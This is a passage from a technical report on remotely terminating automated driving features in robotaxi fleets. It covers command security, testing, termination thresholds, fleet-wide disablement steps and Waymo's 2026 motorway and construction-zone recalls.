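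Signatures block commands from people who do not have the key, but not from an intruder who takes over an employee's account, because the system will sign whatever the intruder requests. The company can limit the damage by using separate keys, so that the key for stopping a single taxi cannot sign a command for the whole fleet. It can also send a fleet-wide command to 20 vehicles first and watch for anything unusual for a minute. The fleet drives about 400 km in that minute, which is acceptable when the company is responding to an uncertain warning but perhaps too far after a serious crash.

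Stricter checks can also make a vehicle reject a genuine command. A vehicle that missed the last change of keys will reject a real termination command along with false ones. Accepting any message that looks like a stop order would be worse, because then anyone could stop the vehicle. An expiring permission helps here too, since a vehicle that cannot verify the command also cannot verify a renewal, and its permission will run out.

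The threats listed in Regulation No. 155 include manipulation of functions that operate vehicle systems remotely, such as remote keys and immobilisers, and the regulation requires security controls for systems with remote access. The list does not mention remote termination, but a termination command resembles an immobiliser that also works while the car is moving. Manufacturers must also carry out an exhaustive risk assessment that covers interactions with external systems, so they could not reasonably leave out the server that sends the command. They must test their protections before approval, and the authority then tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high.

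These duties last until no vehicle of the type is in operation, which could be twenty years after the first sale. UNECE lists short encryption keys with a long period of validity as a weakness, so the company will have to change keys over those years and get the new ones to the vehicles. It must also report on its monitoring at least once a year, and its certificate for managing cybersecurity is valid for at most three years.

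The Regulation requires manufacturers to deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe" but sets no numerical limit, and it sets no delivery time for a termination command. It also leaves rules on authorised access to a vehicle's functions to other laws, so a company could protect the command well and still have no legal right to use it on a customer's car.

Manufacturers can find detailed methods in technical standards. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* says the requirements of Regulation No. 155 map closely to ISO 21434, and names ISO 24089 as the nearest equivalent for Regulation No. 156. Neither the regulations nor good encryption will help if the control centre loses power. The Australian National Transport Commission's *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* lists physical security and disruption of remote operation centres among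 the added risks of remote operation. A second site should therefore be able to authorise and sign a termination without the first.

### Testing

Bench tests come first because they put no one in danger. Engineers connect the vehicle's real computers to a simulated network and send commands with a wrong signature, an old serial number or another vehicle's address. The computers should reject and log each command. The engineers should also cut the power at different points, especially after the computers receive the command but before they set the lock, and check whether the feature becomes available when the power returns.

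Track tests should send the command to a moving vehicle on a straight road, in the middle of a lane change, halfway through a junction and after another fallback has begun. Wolf and colleagues assume in their framework that every minimal risk manoeuvre ends safely, and say that an emergency stop would otherwise be necessary. Track tests have to check that assumption, preferably with the kind of fault that might prompt a termination, because a taxi that stops safely with working sensors may not do so when it cannot detect cyclists.

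Drills then use the real control centre, real keys and a few vehicles from the fleet, starting with parked taxis and moving on to taxis without passengers. Small drills can easily miss delivery failures. If each vehicle independently has a 96% chance of acknowledging the command, a drill with 20 vehicles has a 44% chance of a perfect result, even though the same command would miss about 80 taxis across the fleet. The company can get a better estimate by sending all 2,000 vehicles a harmless test message that follows the same route and asks only for a reply. This tests delivery but not the lock, so the company still needs the smaller drills. Wolf and colleagues propose testing the connection between operator and vehicle before each period of service, and the company could send the test message then.

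Loss of signal needs separate tests before the command is delivered, after it is delivered and during the stop. A taxi that loses contact after locking its feature should finish its stop and send the missing acknowledgements once it reconnects. One that loses contact before delivery should keep driving only until its permission expires, which testers can check by shielding the vehicle from radio signals and waiting. The EU rules described by the French ministry require approval authorities to assess loss of connectivity, and require tests in which a remote operator overrides the system. They also call for scenarios in which the operator is absent.

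The vehicle will often receive the same command more than once, because the server resends it until the vehicle acknowledges it. A repeated command should not restart the stop or make a stationary taxi move again. The vehicle only needs to confirm that it has already locked the feature.

Conflicting commands need an order of priority. A rescission may arrive before the termination it cancels, so the vehicle should use the serial numbers to ignore the older termination when it arrives. A remote assistant may tell a taxi to continue just after a termination arrives, and the lock should override that instruction. The hardest conflict is between a termination and one of California's emergency orders to leave an area, because the taxi can only drive out by using a feature that the company considers dangerous. The company has to choose a rule in advance and test it, since a vehicle with two valid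 orders will otherwise follow whichever one its software processes first.

Companies will have to write much of this test programme themselves. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* includes performance tests, for example, but it covers support that helps a vehicle continue its trip on a predefined route.

### What to record

Each test and each real termination should produce the same four measures, so that the company can compare them over time.

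| Measure | How to count it | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | From approval in the control centre to the vehicle's reply that it has locked the feature | Within a minute for 1,920 vehicles, if the server sends the command as soon as the approver agrees |
| Time to a safe state | From approval until the vehicle has stopped safely or a person has taken over | Must come from track tests and drills; delivery figures do not give it |
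| Share unreached | Intended vehicles with no acknowledgement after a fixed time, divided by all intended vehicles | 80 of 2,000, or 4%, after one minute |
| Wrongly terminated vehicles | Vehicles outside the intended group that lose the feature, including through a network outage | None if all 2,000 have the fault; all 2,000 if a healthy fleet loses contact for longer than its permissions last |

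The company should report moving and parked vehicles separately. If the 800 moving taxis each take 40 seconds to reach a safe state and the 1,200 parked ones take none, the average is 16 seconds, although no moving taxi stopped that quickly. The company should also report the slowest vehicles' times, because a fleet in which most taxis stop in 30 seconds may still contain one that drives for another hour.

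## Deciding whether to terminate and how widely

The company in the example can lock the city driving feature in most of its 2,000 robotaxis within a minute, but it may need hours or days to decide whether it should. It has to act on partial evidence because usually nobody knows yet what went wrong. It must also choose how many taxis to include, from one to the entire fleet.

### Signals that can start a decision

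Engineers may at first learn little from an injury crash, although it is the most obvious signal. Another driver may have caused it, and one crash seldom shows whether other vehicles share the problem. Repeated near misses give engineers more to compare. If the fleet has ten near misses for every injury, engineers will have thirty to study by the time three injuries are recorded.

A monitoring threshold can catch a change that nobody would notice on a single trip, such as a slow rise in hard braking after an update. But a company that monitors only hard braking will probably get many alarms from ordinary traffic. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and parts suppliers, examined the triggers that make a heavy vehicle's recorder save data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they judged sudden deceleration an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for storing data over several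 months.

A supplier may report a fault before it has caused any incident on the road. If a camera maker reports that one batch lets in moisture, the company can look up which taxis carry those cameras. After a security breach, by contrast, past incidents are almost no guide to future ones, because an intruder who has interfered with one vehicle may be able to interfere with all of them at once. A regulator's order requires the company to act but may not specify how.

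Changes in the road or weather, such as temporary lane markings on a motorway or a flood, can also take a sound feature outside the conditions in which the company tested it, even if the vehicles have not changed.

July 2026 proposals for the draft guidance to the UN rules give interrupted remote interaction as an example of a communication issue and failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions as an example of a maintenance issue. Either issue alone would rarely justify termination. But poor sensor calibration at a depot could explain a cluster of near misses better than a software fault would.

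A failure to reach a minimal risk condition is also reportable. But SAE pointed out in a proposal published by UNECE that the regulatory text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way there. The expert group has deferred the question of stopping places that contribute to a collision until its next phase. A company should therefore keep its own count of taxis that stop on level crossings or just beyond a blind bend.

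### From a signal to a finding of unreasonable risk

Under the UN rules, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles after sale and report certain occurrences to the authorities. Each vehicle must also have a data storage system that makes safety-relevant data available for oversight (UN News, 2026). According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the aim is to get an early indication that a system is responding differently from the one that passed its assessment before approval. Monitoring continues after remote software updates, which can introduce new faults.

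The manufacturer first has to classify what happened. UNECE treats collisions as critical occurrences and bases the reporting threshold on the trigger of the vehicle's crash recorder. Failures to meet the driving requirements are a separate class, which would include systematic or repeated deviations under a July 2026 proposal. Under the same proposal, if one of these failures reveals an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer would need to send only a single report that identifies the risk.

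The European Commission and its Joint Research Centre proposed guidance in May under which manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but would not always have to take corrective action. The decision would depend on the consequences of the problem and the impact of making a change, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These criteria suit termination well because they allow the manufacturer to consider the harm that switching a feature off may cause.

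SAE proposed that the manufacturer should decide whether a performance issue is an unreasonable risk by judging the frequency and severity of the deviations within the declared ODD. The factors in the guidance would be examples, and none would establish such a risk by itself. A later UNECE proposal kept the focus on the feature's ability to drive within its ODD, but deleted references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding overall thresholds for hazard exposure. Without them, the finding depends more on judgement, and an authority has fewer criteria to cite when a manufacturer denies that there is a problem.

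This test is a poor fit for the stray taxi on the motorway, because the taxi is outside its ODD. Operation outside the ODD is a separate reporting topic, and the experts were still working on examples and metrics for it in spring 2026.

More precise rules may follow. In October the European Commission proposed measurable criteria for classes of occurrence, an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, and explicit links from findings to corrective action and review of the approval. The United Kingdom complained the same month that the wording of the definition of "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance is not due for adoption until March 2027. For now, a company that wants a numerical threshold at which it must terminate a feature has to set its own.

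It also cannot rely on authorities to warn each other in time. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed amendment to UN Regulation No. 157, the older rules on automated lane keeping, would give approval authorities 14 days to upload information on remedial action to a shared database. The example fleet drives 8.4 million km in that time.

Safety performance indicators could give earlier warning. The European Commission tested two of them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of people driving their own cars. The indicator based on following distance scored 0.883, GlobalAutoRegs reports, where guessing would score 0.5. This means it rates a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The indicator based on time to collision scored 0.832.

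An indicator that good might flag 80% of crashes but also 20% of normal driving. If the example fleet drives 60,000 stretches of 10 km a day, that makes about 12,000 false alarms daily. A single flag is therefore nearly worthless, but a jump to 12,600 would be far outside chance variation if the stretches are independent. Heavy rain could cause the same jump, so engineers should compare the day with other wet days before attributing the jump to the software.

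### Choosing the scope

A narrow termination leaves more of the service running, but it is enough only if the company knows more about the cause.

| Scope | What the company must know | What would show that the scope is too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | The cause is peculiar to that vehicle, such as a damaged sensor or a bad repair | An undamaged vehicle makes the same mistake |
| One software version | Other versions lack the fault, and have not merely been lucky so far | An older version fails when engineers replay the incident in simulation |
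| One road type or area | The hazard depends on something found only there, and vehicles can reliably stay away | The same misjudgement occurs elsewhere |
| One feature | No other feature uses the faulty component | Another feature shows the fault in tests |
| The whole fleet, with every automated feature | Only that a serious hazard is credible and that nobody can yet confine it | Another company's vehicles use the same component |

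Restricting the feature to certain roads is not strictly termination, but it belongs among the choices because it is often the main alternative.

The pattern of incidents can suggest how widely to terminate a feature well before engineers find the cause, but a pattern based on few incidents can mislead. Suppose 10% of the fleet's distance is on motorways and the first two injuries both happen there. The chance of this would be 1% if harm were spread evenly over the distance driven, but 25% if half of all harm occurred on motorways and half elsewhere. The two injuries are therefore good evidence that the feature is more dangerous on motorways, but they do little to show that it is safe on other roads.

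Software design affects how well engineers can diagnose a failure. Japan told the UN expert group in October 2026 that end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision, make root causes difficult to find and behaviour difficult to reproduce, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A company with such a system may learn where and when it fails without isolating a faulty component. The company can still restrict the feature by road, weather or version, but it would struggle to show that a second feature running on the same model is unaffected.

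After a security breach, the company should determine which vehicles the intruder could have reached with the stolen access and terminate the feature in all of them, including those that seem to be working normally. It should not base the scope of the termination on where incidents happened.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of stopping

The rates in this calculation are invented. The fleet drives 600,000 km a day, and the suspected fault injures someone once per 2 million km, which gives 0.3 expected injuries a day. If the company spends two days confirming the fault while the taxis keep driving, the expected number of injuries is 0.6, and the chance that the fault injures at least one person is about 45%.

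If all the harm arises on motorways, where the fleet drives 60,000 km a day, the fault injures someone once per 200,000 km of motorway. Barring the taxis from motorways then prevents all 0.3 injuries a day and keeps 90% of the distance. If the harm is instead spread evenly over all roads, the same restriction prevents only 0.03 injuries a day, and the fault would still cause about 0.54 injuries during two days of confirmation.

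The company will not know the rate this precisely. If its estimate comes from one injury in 2 million km, a 95% confidence interval runs from about one injury per 360,000 km to one per 79 million km. For the fleet, that range means anywhere from 1.7 expected injuries a day to fewer than 0.01. Near misses, simulation and replays of the incident are valuable because they can help narrow the range without waiting for more of the injuries that termination is meant to prevent.

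Unnecessary termination also causes harm, because most passengers still have to travel. Some will find a human driver, and others may be left at the roadside at night or in a stopped taxi that blocks an ambulance. Suppose a properly working automated taxi is involved in one injury per 10 million km, and the human drivers who replace it are involved in one per 4 million km. If human drivers cover the whole distance instead, the expected injuries over two days, excluding harm from the stops themselves, are as follows.

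| Choice for two days | Fault on motorways only | Fault on all roads | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Bar motorways | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Terminate the feature | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On these numbers, termination is better than carrying on if the company thinks the fault is more than 30% likely to be real. If any fault would be confined to motorways, barring the feature from them is worthwhile at a probability of about 3%, because this does little harm when the alarm is false. Barring it from motorways is also better than full termination unless the chance of a fault affecting all roads exceeds 30%. A company can therefore restrict motorway use within minutes on weak evidence, but it should not treat the restriction as sufficient until it has better evidence about the other roads.

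The 30% figure depends on what replaces the feature. It falls to 5% if people drive only half the distance instead, because some passengers take a train or stay at home. If one in every 10,000 stops injures someone, stopping 800 moving taxis adds 0.08 expected injuries and raises the figure from 30% to 43% for a two-day termination. Owners of cars with the carmaker's motorway feature would drive nearly all the distance themselves, so the main question is whether they drive better than the faulty software.

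An acceptable average can also hide a serious risk in particular situations. Suppose the fault injures someone only once per 20 million km, but the cause is that the feature fails to recognise wheelchair users at night. The fleet would still be safer overall than the human drivers in the example. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) distinguishes microscopic risk, which a system poses in a single scene or scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average across a system. In this case, the microscopic risk when the feature encounters a wheelchair user at night looks unacceptable even though the macroscopic risk looks acceptable.

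The law gives some weight to both. The European Commission requires manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable safety risks to its occupants and other road users, and the UN benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A British proposal would let manufacturers apply that benchmark by modelling a reference driver or by assessing behaviour, as long as they explain their method. A careful driver would see the wheelchair, so the feature falls short on either approach. Opponents of termination could fairly reply that human drivers would injure more people in total, but those injuries would fall on the public at large, while the known defect puts the risk on one group that gets little of the benefit. Expected harm is also a better guide when a fault is unconfirmed than when the company can already describe it. The company should at least disable the feature at night,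 and if that cannot confine the defect, it should terminate the feature.

### Preparing the decision

A company should set its thresholds for termination in advance, because few people can do this calculation well an hour after a crash, with reporters calling. BSI requires abort criteria for test vehicles to come from a risk assessment, and a commercial service could set its thresholds the same way. SAE's *AVSC Best Practice for Metrics and Methods for Assessing Safety Performance* recommends metrics that give a manufacturer evidence for deploying and monitoring a driverless fleet. A company could also use these metrics to define when to stop the fleet.

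A lower threshold for termination misses fewer faults but causes more false alarms. Suppose the company terminates the feature after two injuries in a week, whatever their cause. At the invented rates, a healthy fleet would reach that number in about 7% of weeks, or three or four times a year, and a faulty one would have a 72% chance of reaching it in its first week. Requiring three injuries cuts false alarms to under 1% of weeks, but it also lowers the chance of catching the fault in the first week to 46%. The company might therefore restrict the feature and investigate urgently after two injuries, and terminate it immediately only after three injuries or after any crash in which the recording plainly shows that the software was at fault.

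Under the draft UN guidance, a manufacturer's safety policy should describe an organisational structure and governance suited to its needs, which leaves the company to decide who may order a termination. The company should make one named person on every shift, with a deputy, responsible for the thresholds and let that person act without consulting the board. During a ten-hour overnight wait for an executive, the fleet would drive about 250,000 km, with 0.125 expected injuries. The named person can also be the second approver of the command, so the two-person check need not add another delay.

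When one company builds the software and another runs the taxis, their contract should state which of them can terminate the feature without the other's consent. The European Commission's October proposals would divide design and operational responsibilities between manufacturers and operators. Until such a rule exists, either company should be able to stop the feature, because each may see a danger the other has missed.

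The person who decides whether to terminate should not have a bonus that depends on completed trips, or report to the manager responsible for revenue. But an independent safety officer may be blamed for a crash and never hear about the passengers stranded by a needless stop, and will then terminate too readily. The company can correct for this by reviewing false alarms as seriously as late decisions.

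MITRE's *Management of safety risk in automated driving systems* (2021) recommends a formal programme in which developers identify hazards systematically, mitigate unacceptable risks and monitor them with safety data. For a termination decision, that requires a written record, made at the time, of what the company knew, how likely it thought the fault was, which scopes it considered, why it chose the one it did, and when it will review the decision. Decisions to keep driving need the same record, since investigators will ask about those first if someone is hurt. The vehicle's own data may not help much because, according to the British list of problems in the UN rules, those rules lack provisions for recording a remote termination.

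At its next review, the company should check whether the motorway restriction is working, since draft UN guidance describes safety assurance as a continuous process of monitoring how effective safety measures are. If near misses of the same kind continue on city streets the next morning, the restriction is too narrow and the company should terminate the feature.

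## Disabling a feature across a fleet

Suppose that near misses continue on city streets after the company has barred its taxis from motorways. The shift supervisor then terminates the city driving feature in all 2,000 taxis. Most taxis receive the command within a minute, but staff will be dealing with its effects for the rest of the day. They need to follow a fixed order of steps, because taking one too early can strand passengers or erase evidence.

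### Parked taxis and moving taxis

Blocking new activations comes first because it does the least harm. Keeping a parked taxi where it is endangers nobody, and the number of moving taxis falls quickly once the company stops dispatching. If trips last 20 minutes and start evenly over time, 40 of the 800 moving taxis finish every minute, so only 400 are still driving ten minutes after the last dispatch.

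Stopping dispatch alone is a weak safeguard, because a depot worker could still start the feature to move a taxi to a charger. The lock in the vehicle prevents that. The company also has to halt any update that would install the faulty version on more taxis, and flag vehicles in workshops with their computers disconnected. These vehicles will miss the command and may return to service a week later, when nobody is looking for them.

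Whether a moving taxi should stop at once, pull over or finish its trip depends on the hazard. For a fleet-wide command, it also depends on how many people can collect stranded vehicles. If 40 recovery crews each need 45 minutes per taxi, they would take 15 hours to clear 800 stranded taxis. If 600 of those taxis could safely drive to a depot first, the crews would clear the other 200 in under four hours.

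Where the hazard allows it, the company can also terminate the feature in one group of taxis at a time. It should start with taxis on the kind of street where the near misses happened. Taxis that are crowded together should not all stop at once, because sixty of them stopped outside a stadium after a match could block every road around it.

### Whom to tell first

Passengers in moving taxis need to know first, if possible before the car slows down, that the trip is ending, whether to stay inside, and how they will get home. People waiting at the kerb come next, since some are alone at night and their car will not arrive. The emergency services need a live map of the stopped taxis so that an ambulance controller can send crews around them.

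A company should tell regulators on the same day it disables a feature, even where the law allows longer. In the United States, the five-day period for reporting a defect starts when the company decides that a defect exists, which may be weeks after it disabled the feature. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, restricted motorway driving in May 2026. It said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* that it had notified state and federal regulators on its own initiative, as well as filing a recall.

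### Accounting for every vehicle

To confirm coverage, the company compares the acknowledgements with its list of vehicles that should have lost the feature. It should then check the result against data that do not come from the locking software, such as position records. If a taxi acknowledges the lock and then travels 3 km with nobody at the wheel, the acknowledgement is wrong. The company should also check the list against production, repair and test records, because comparing acknowledgements with the list cannot reveal a vehicle that was never on it.

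A company that owns its fleet already has most of the information it needs to identify the vehicles affected by a recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo knew the driverless capabilities and software of each vehicle because it owned them all, and it used this information to identify the vehicles affected by its June recall.

In the example, 80 taxis have not acknowledged the command, and the 32 on the road are the urgent ones. Staff can ring the passenger, if there is one, and ask whether the car is still moving. They can also send someone to wait at the destination. The other 48 are parked, mostly in known places, so depot workers with a list can find and immobilise them by hand. If a taxi is still driving after these steps, the company has to stop it individually.

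Engineers should preserve the evidence before anyone repairs anything, because a taxi's recorder may overwrite its oldest data within days and an update replaces the software that caused the near misses. The company should copy the recordings from the taxis involved and from a few that drove the same streets without trouble. It should also keep a complete copy of the faulty software so that engineers can replay the incidents on it.

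The company will need these records for years. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to Waymo about the June recall, states that Waymo must submit eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. Any notices about the recall must also reach the agency within five days of being sent.

### When the cars belong to their owners

The carmaker with the faulty motorway feature can only lock it remotely, because customers decide when they drive and there is no dispatching to stop. The lock depends on connections that the carmaker does not control. An owner may have sold the car, taken it abroad or let the data subscription lapse. If the carmaker has sold 5,000 cars and cannot reach 2% of them, it has to find 100 cars across several countries, with no depot staff to send. It can write letters and ask dealers to look out for the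 cars. Unless the feature runs on an expiring permission, some of these cars will probably keep the faulty version for months.

Disabling the feature in cars that are already driving themselves is easier if someone capable is in the driving seat. A few hundred drivers take over and carry on, and the carmaker needs no recovery crews. The request to take over should be short, and the carmaker should wait until the car is parked to explain it, because a driver who has just taken the wheel at 110 km/h should not be reading about a software fault.

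Unlike taxi passengers, owners may have paid for the feature and want a partial refund, or they may refuse an update that they expect to remove it. Waymo did not have to notify owners or dealers about its June recall, since it owned every affected vehicle. A carmaker would have to notify them, and its formal letters could arrive weeks after the feature had disappeared from the dashboard. The carmaker therefore has to explain the termination properly in the message shown in the car.

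A carmaker can quickly withdraw software from customers' cars. In October 2021, version 10.3 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, gave false collision warnings and sometimes made cars brake unexpectedly. Within about a day, Tesla was returning cars to the previous version, and it soon released a corrected version. The company filed a recall of nearly 12,000 cars several days later.

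This is good evidence about speed, but we can learn little from it about driverless vehicles. Each of those cars had a driver who was responsible for watching the road, so Tesla did not have to plan any stops. Going back to the previous version also works only if that version is sound. Waymo's June recall covered systems produced since March 2022, so its engineers probably had no fault-free version to go back to.

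### Waymo's restrictions in April and May 2026

Waymo's motorway service is the best-documented case of a company withdrawing one kind of automated driving from a whole fleet. In Phoenix, a Waymo taxi drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more such events occurred on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them on 20 April. It restricted motorway driving until Waymo had improved how its vehicles got information about closures and responded to them.

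The recall report does not state where this restriction applied or when it ended. Waymo's taxis were driving on motorways in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, so the restriction either applied only in certain places or had already ended. That day, seven of them drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's report, the system may have given too much weight to avoiding other motorway hazards, or it may not have recognised the construction zone.

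Elliot Slade was travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco with his fiancée in May when their robotaxi sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit, according to his account in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Slade thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the motorway for a residential neighbourhood.

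The committee restricted motorway driving again on 19 May, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. The pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation system, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

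The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started returning to motorways on 25 June, and finished the installation on 29 June. For those four days, the company was using motorways while some vehicles may still have been running the old version. Checking each vehicle's version before it joined a motorway would have made this safe, but the recall report does not mention such a check. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return only on 29 July, so the first weeks may have involved few trips or no paying passengers.

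### The November incidents and California's ban

On 5 November three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo taxi tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the taxi to slow it down.

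California's DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November to bar the company from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any motorway in the state. The change does not affect its service on other streets. Jonathan Groveman, the department's spokesperson, called the driverless motorway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the taxis had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The department also noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

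The ban will stay in force until Waymo shows the department that its corrective actions are effective. According to CBS News, the department wants evidence that the driverless vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It will then review the corrections and decide whether motorway driving can resume. No reports had emerged by early December that it had lifted the ban.

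Waymo also paused commercial motorway rides in every market that had them, which by then included Austin. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, an Associated Press report, dates the pause to 11 November, the same day as the ban. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, writing on 21 November, dates it to "Wednesday", which would be the 18th. Kelety's date is more reliable because it comes from a Waymo spokesperson describing when the pause took effect. The public learned of the ban and the pause only on 17 November, which probably explains Hogan's later date. If Kelety is right, passengers had slower trips for almost a week before any public explanation.

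On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed motorway lanes, and the other, which followed a collision, concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand.

The closed-lane recall complicates the sequence of events. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the recall notice for at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the vehicles' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three more vehicles entered lanes that cones marked as closed. The DMV dates its three-taxi incident to 5 November, before the update. Either two such incidents happened within a week, or one of the dates is wrong. A second incident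 would mean that the update had failed almost immediately.

### What is public about the method

In its letter about the June recall, NHTSA records that Waymo "modified the scope of vehicle operations to restrict freeway driving". A recall over flooded roads that spring shows in more detail what such a change can involve. On 20 April, an empty taxi in San Antonio detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo barred all 3,791 affected vehicles from operating in conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using "weather-related operational controls" and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

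A change to the maps could also keep taxis off motorways, because the system would stop planning routes that use them. But neither the June recall report nor the letter explains whether Waymo changed the maps, sent each vehicle a command or altered only its dispatching. They also don't state how long the restriction took to reach the fleet, or what happened to taxis already on a motorway. The statements about the November pause are no more specific. It is therefore unclear whether any of these restrictions was a remote termination in the UN sense, and none can be used as evidence that a termination command works.

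The November pause does not appear to have been a complete lock. Waymo told the Associated Press that it was still testing on motorways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so at least some vehicles could still drive themselves there. Any company that wants to repair a feature will need a similar exception. The safest exception covers a short list of named vehicles and requires a trained driver in each. An exemption for a whole class of staff or software would be easy to misuse and hard to check.

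### Restrictions narrower than the fault

Waymo's April measures dealt with planned closures and ramp signs, but the May incidents involved cones on the motorway itself. The wider fault was that the system handled construction zones badly, regardless of how it reached them.

In April, the evidence that the fault was confined to Phoenix was weaker than it looked. All six incursions had happened there, but the five on 19 April may well have involved the same closure, which would leave only two independent events. Suppose Phoenix accounted for a quarter of Waymo's motorway driving (an invented figure) and the fault was equally likely to appear anywhere. Six independent events would all fall in Phoenix about once in 4,000 times, but two would both fall there once in 16.

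Taxis with the same software tend to repeat a mistake when they meet the same cones, so a quick local block is useful even before anyone understands the cause. After the first confirmed incursion, the company can bar the whole fleet from that stretch of road within minutes, while the committee decides about the rest of the network. The recall report does not give the times of the seven incursions on 18 May, so it is unclear how many of them a block would have prevented.

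The June repair may have been too narrow as well. It improved the response to emergency vehicles when a taxi detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on a motorway with no construction nearby, so the improvement might not have applied to the taxi on Interstate 280. The June recall also covered only the fifth-generation system, while the incidents behind the November recall involved the sixth too.

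The flood restriction follows the same pattern. Waymo limited its taxis' operation on 20 April, and in May it paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets. These cases support giving every narrow restriction an expiry date. When that date arrives, the company should have to either show that the fault is as narrow as it assumed or widen the restriction. The cases don't prove that Waymo should have stopped all service at the first incident, which would have put many passengers into cars with human drivers.

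### Recalls that follow the disablement

In each of Waymo's recent recalls, the company acted on the vehicles before it filed the recall.

| Recall | First action on the vehicles | Recall filed | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Software update, late 2025 | December 2025 | Installed in all affected vehicles |
| Flooded roads | Restriction, 20 April 2026 | 1 May | Restriction in place, final remedy in development |
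| Construction zones | Restriction, 19 May | 12 June | In development |
| Closed motorway lanes | Pause, 11 November | 19 November | In development |
| Traffic directed by hand | Software update, completed 6 November | 19 November | Update complete |

For the four recalls of 2026, the delay ranged from 8 to 24 days. Disabling the feature before filing is right for safety, since nobody should leave a dangerous feature running while lawyers prepare the papers, but it makes recalls a poor guide to which features are switched off. Someone who followed only the federal filings would not have learned that Waymo's taxis had left the motorways until mid-June, less than two weeks before they returned.

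The size of a recall also doesn't show how much automated driving has stopped. The flood recall covered 3,791 taxis, but they kept working wherever the restriction allowed. Waymo has pointed out that a recall of this kind does not take vehicles off the road. To know how much has stopped, a regulator needs a separate notice, sent when the company acts, that lists the feature, the area and the number of vehicles.

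A fault may remain after an update is complete. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected taxi already had new software meant to stop it from setting off again while a school bus's red lights were still flashing. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether that software had worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

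### Gaps between jurisdictions

California's ban applies only in California. Waymo chose to withdraw its taxis from motorways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. It could have complied with the order and still carried passengers on motorways in those three states, including Arizona, where the first six incursions of the year had happened. NHTSA has authority across the country, but its recall powers would not have stopped the taxis that week.

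The same gap will reappear when the service returns. Waymo's pause outside California is voluntary, so unless another authority intervenes, the company could resume service in Phoenix with a repair that California is still reviewing or has rejected. Arizona, Florida and Texas could reduce that risk with little effort by asking Waymo for the evidence it gives to California.

A company can close the gap itself by tying its restriction to the software and applying it wherever that software runs. Waymo did roughly this for paying passengers with its nationwide pause. The company should then keep the restriction in place everywhere until the strictest regulator with an open case has accepted the repair. It would lose some weeks of motorway rides in places where no authority has objected, and competitors that have had no such incidents would gain from the delay.

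## Stopping one vehicle outside its design domain

Sometimes one vehicle leaves its design domain while the software works properly in the rest of the fleet. If one city taxi strays onto a motorway, terminating the feature in all 2,000 taxis would strand hundreds of passengers. The company needs to stop only that taxi, on a road the feature was not designed for.

### How a vehicle leaves its ODD unnoticed

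Manufacturers have to describe the ODD in some detail. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft GTR, lists geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users. A vehicle can cross any of these limits without detecting it.

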